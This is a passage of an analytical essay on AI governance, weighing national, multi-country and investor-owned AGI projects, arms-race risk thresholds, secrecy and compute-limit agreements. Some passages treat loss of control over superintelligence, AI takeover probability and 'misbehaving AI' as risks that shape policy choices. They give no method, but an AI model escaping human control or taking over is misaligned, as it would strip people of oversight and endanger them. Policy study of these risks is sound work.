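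State control could also change how much risk the people in charge accept. During the Cold War, some Americans thought nuclear war preferable to Soviet rule. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might also accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of their AI. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, it will build the superintelligence. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5% would reverse the decision.

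The Manhattan Project is a partial counterexample. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set the acceptable risk that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million, more than 30,000 times lower than 10%. Hendrycks and colleagues place this after Germany's defeat, when the pressure had eased, but the conversation Compton recalled took place in 1942, when American scientists feared that Germany was ahead. A secret military project could apparently be very cautious about one particular danger even during a race. But physicists could calculate that risk, and nobody can yet do the same for loss of control over AI.

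Secrecy would remove some of the existing checks on developers. An employee who thinks a company's model is unsafe can resign and say so, but an employee of a classified project could go to prison for speaking out. Outside researchers could not test a model that officials never released. Katzke and Futerman also worry that a superintelligence able to defeat foreign armies could help whoever controls it stage a coup at home. Even if the government let Congress and independent inspectors into the project, they would have to restrain people with a stronger hold on power than any previous official had.

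### One Western project or several

Forethought weighs these arguments for the West as a whole and finds it very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad. It tentatively judges that one project would probably be worse than several, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. A single project would have no competitor able to expose its misconduct, and less reason to sell its best models to the public. It would also work so closely with the government that neither would be much of a check on the other.

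Merging American developers could either lengthen or shorten the US lead over China. A larger lead would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous stage, and Berg and Ho estimated that pooling American compute could bring progress forward by about a year. If the lead were eight months at the start, pooling would extend it to twenty. If China merged its own developers in response and gained nine months, the lead would fall to eleven. If bureaucracy and the disruption of the merger then delayed the Americans by six months, their lead would be five months, less than they began with. Only the one-year gain is an estimate, but the example shows how easily the benefit could be lost. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would also find it politically harder to use its lead to pause.

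Forethought lists several findings that would change its mind, such as evidence that China lacked the chips to respond or that regulation could not restrain competing companies. Its judgement also depends on putting the chance of an AI takeover below 10%. A reader who put it at 50% would care more about reducing racing and less about who held power afterwards.

Some arrangements fall between a single AI project and several competing ones. A central project could do only the pretraining and safety tests, then let many companies adapt and sell the models. Or companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. Both would give the state a say over the pace of development without giving it the whole industry. Forethought's later note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, tentatively prefers a project run by several countries.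 It argues that such a monopoly would probably reduce racing and leave more time to deal with misbehaving AI, but could also lead to bureaucracy and poor decisions.

### Open investment as an alternative

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests reducing rivalry between states by having one or more companies, rather than a state project, develop AGI. The companies would follow government safety rules, and buyers everywhere could own shares. Foreign governments could buy them too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The host government would promise not to nationalize the company or force foreigners to sell. Data centers in several countries would make that promise harder to break.

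Bostrom's model depends on the premise that a rival with a share in the profits, and some votes, has less reason to race or attack. He also thinks property law is more dependable than a new institution designed in a hurry. He argues that it would be fairer to the world to use his model than to run an American national project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He expects his model to make the work of China's own developers somewhat less urgent, but not to make China give them up.

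The existing system is already close to this, as Bostrom says, but the events of 2026 show where it falls short. In June, export controls cut off foreign users overnight. In November, anyone with access to American stock markets could buy Anthropic's shares, but the founders kept most of the votes. A Chinese fund with 20% of Anthropic would have received its part of the profits and had no way to prevent the cutoff. Shares might reassure a government that worries about missing the economic gains, but they would do little for one that worries about attack.

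### What high costs would do to a state race

A state can outspend investors because it can tax, borrow more than any company can, and spend without needing a return. If it valued a military lead enough, it could keep funding a race long after private investors had stopped. The forecast focuses on this possibility.

But a state can also leave a race that investors would keep funding. No investor can stop the race alone, because a company that loses one backer can look for another, but a government can stop every developer in its territory by law. If taxpayers are paying, officials also have a budget reason to slow down or stop, which they lack when private investors pay. A project that took the same share of national output as the Manhattan Project would have to compete with pensions and healthcare for funding every year. In 1971 Congress ended funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner, partly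 because of the cost, although Britain, France and the Soviet Union continued with theirs.

High costs could also make an agreement easier. Suppose leaders value a solo victory at 9 in Katzke and Futerman's game, so that each state must be more than 50% confident that the other will hold back. If a rise in costs takes half a point from both payoffs for racing, holding back is better when

10p > 8.5p + 0.5 × (1 − p), or p > 1/4.

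The required confidence halves, although neither state has become more trustworthy.

An agreement to limit training runs works only while frontier models remain expensive to train, and followers can already match a leading model within months using a fraction of the compute. Two states could agree to ban runs above a certain size, then find a few years later that a run small enough to hide could produce the model they had meant to prevent. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, would make an agreement harder to enforce. The states would have to lower the limit as methods improved and accept tighter inspections of their ordinary data centers to keep the same confidence in each other.
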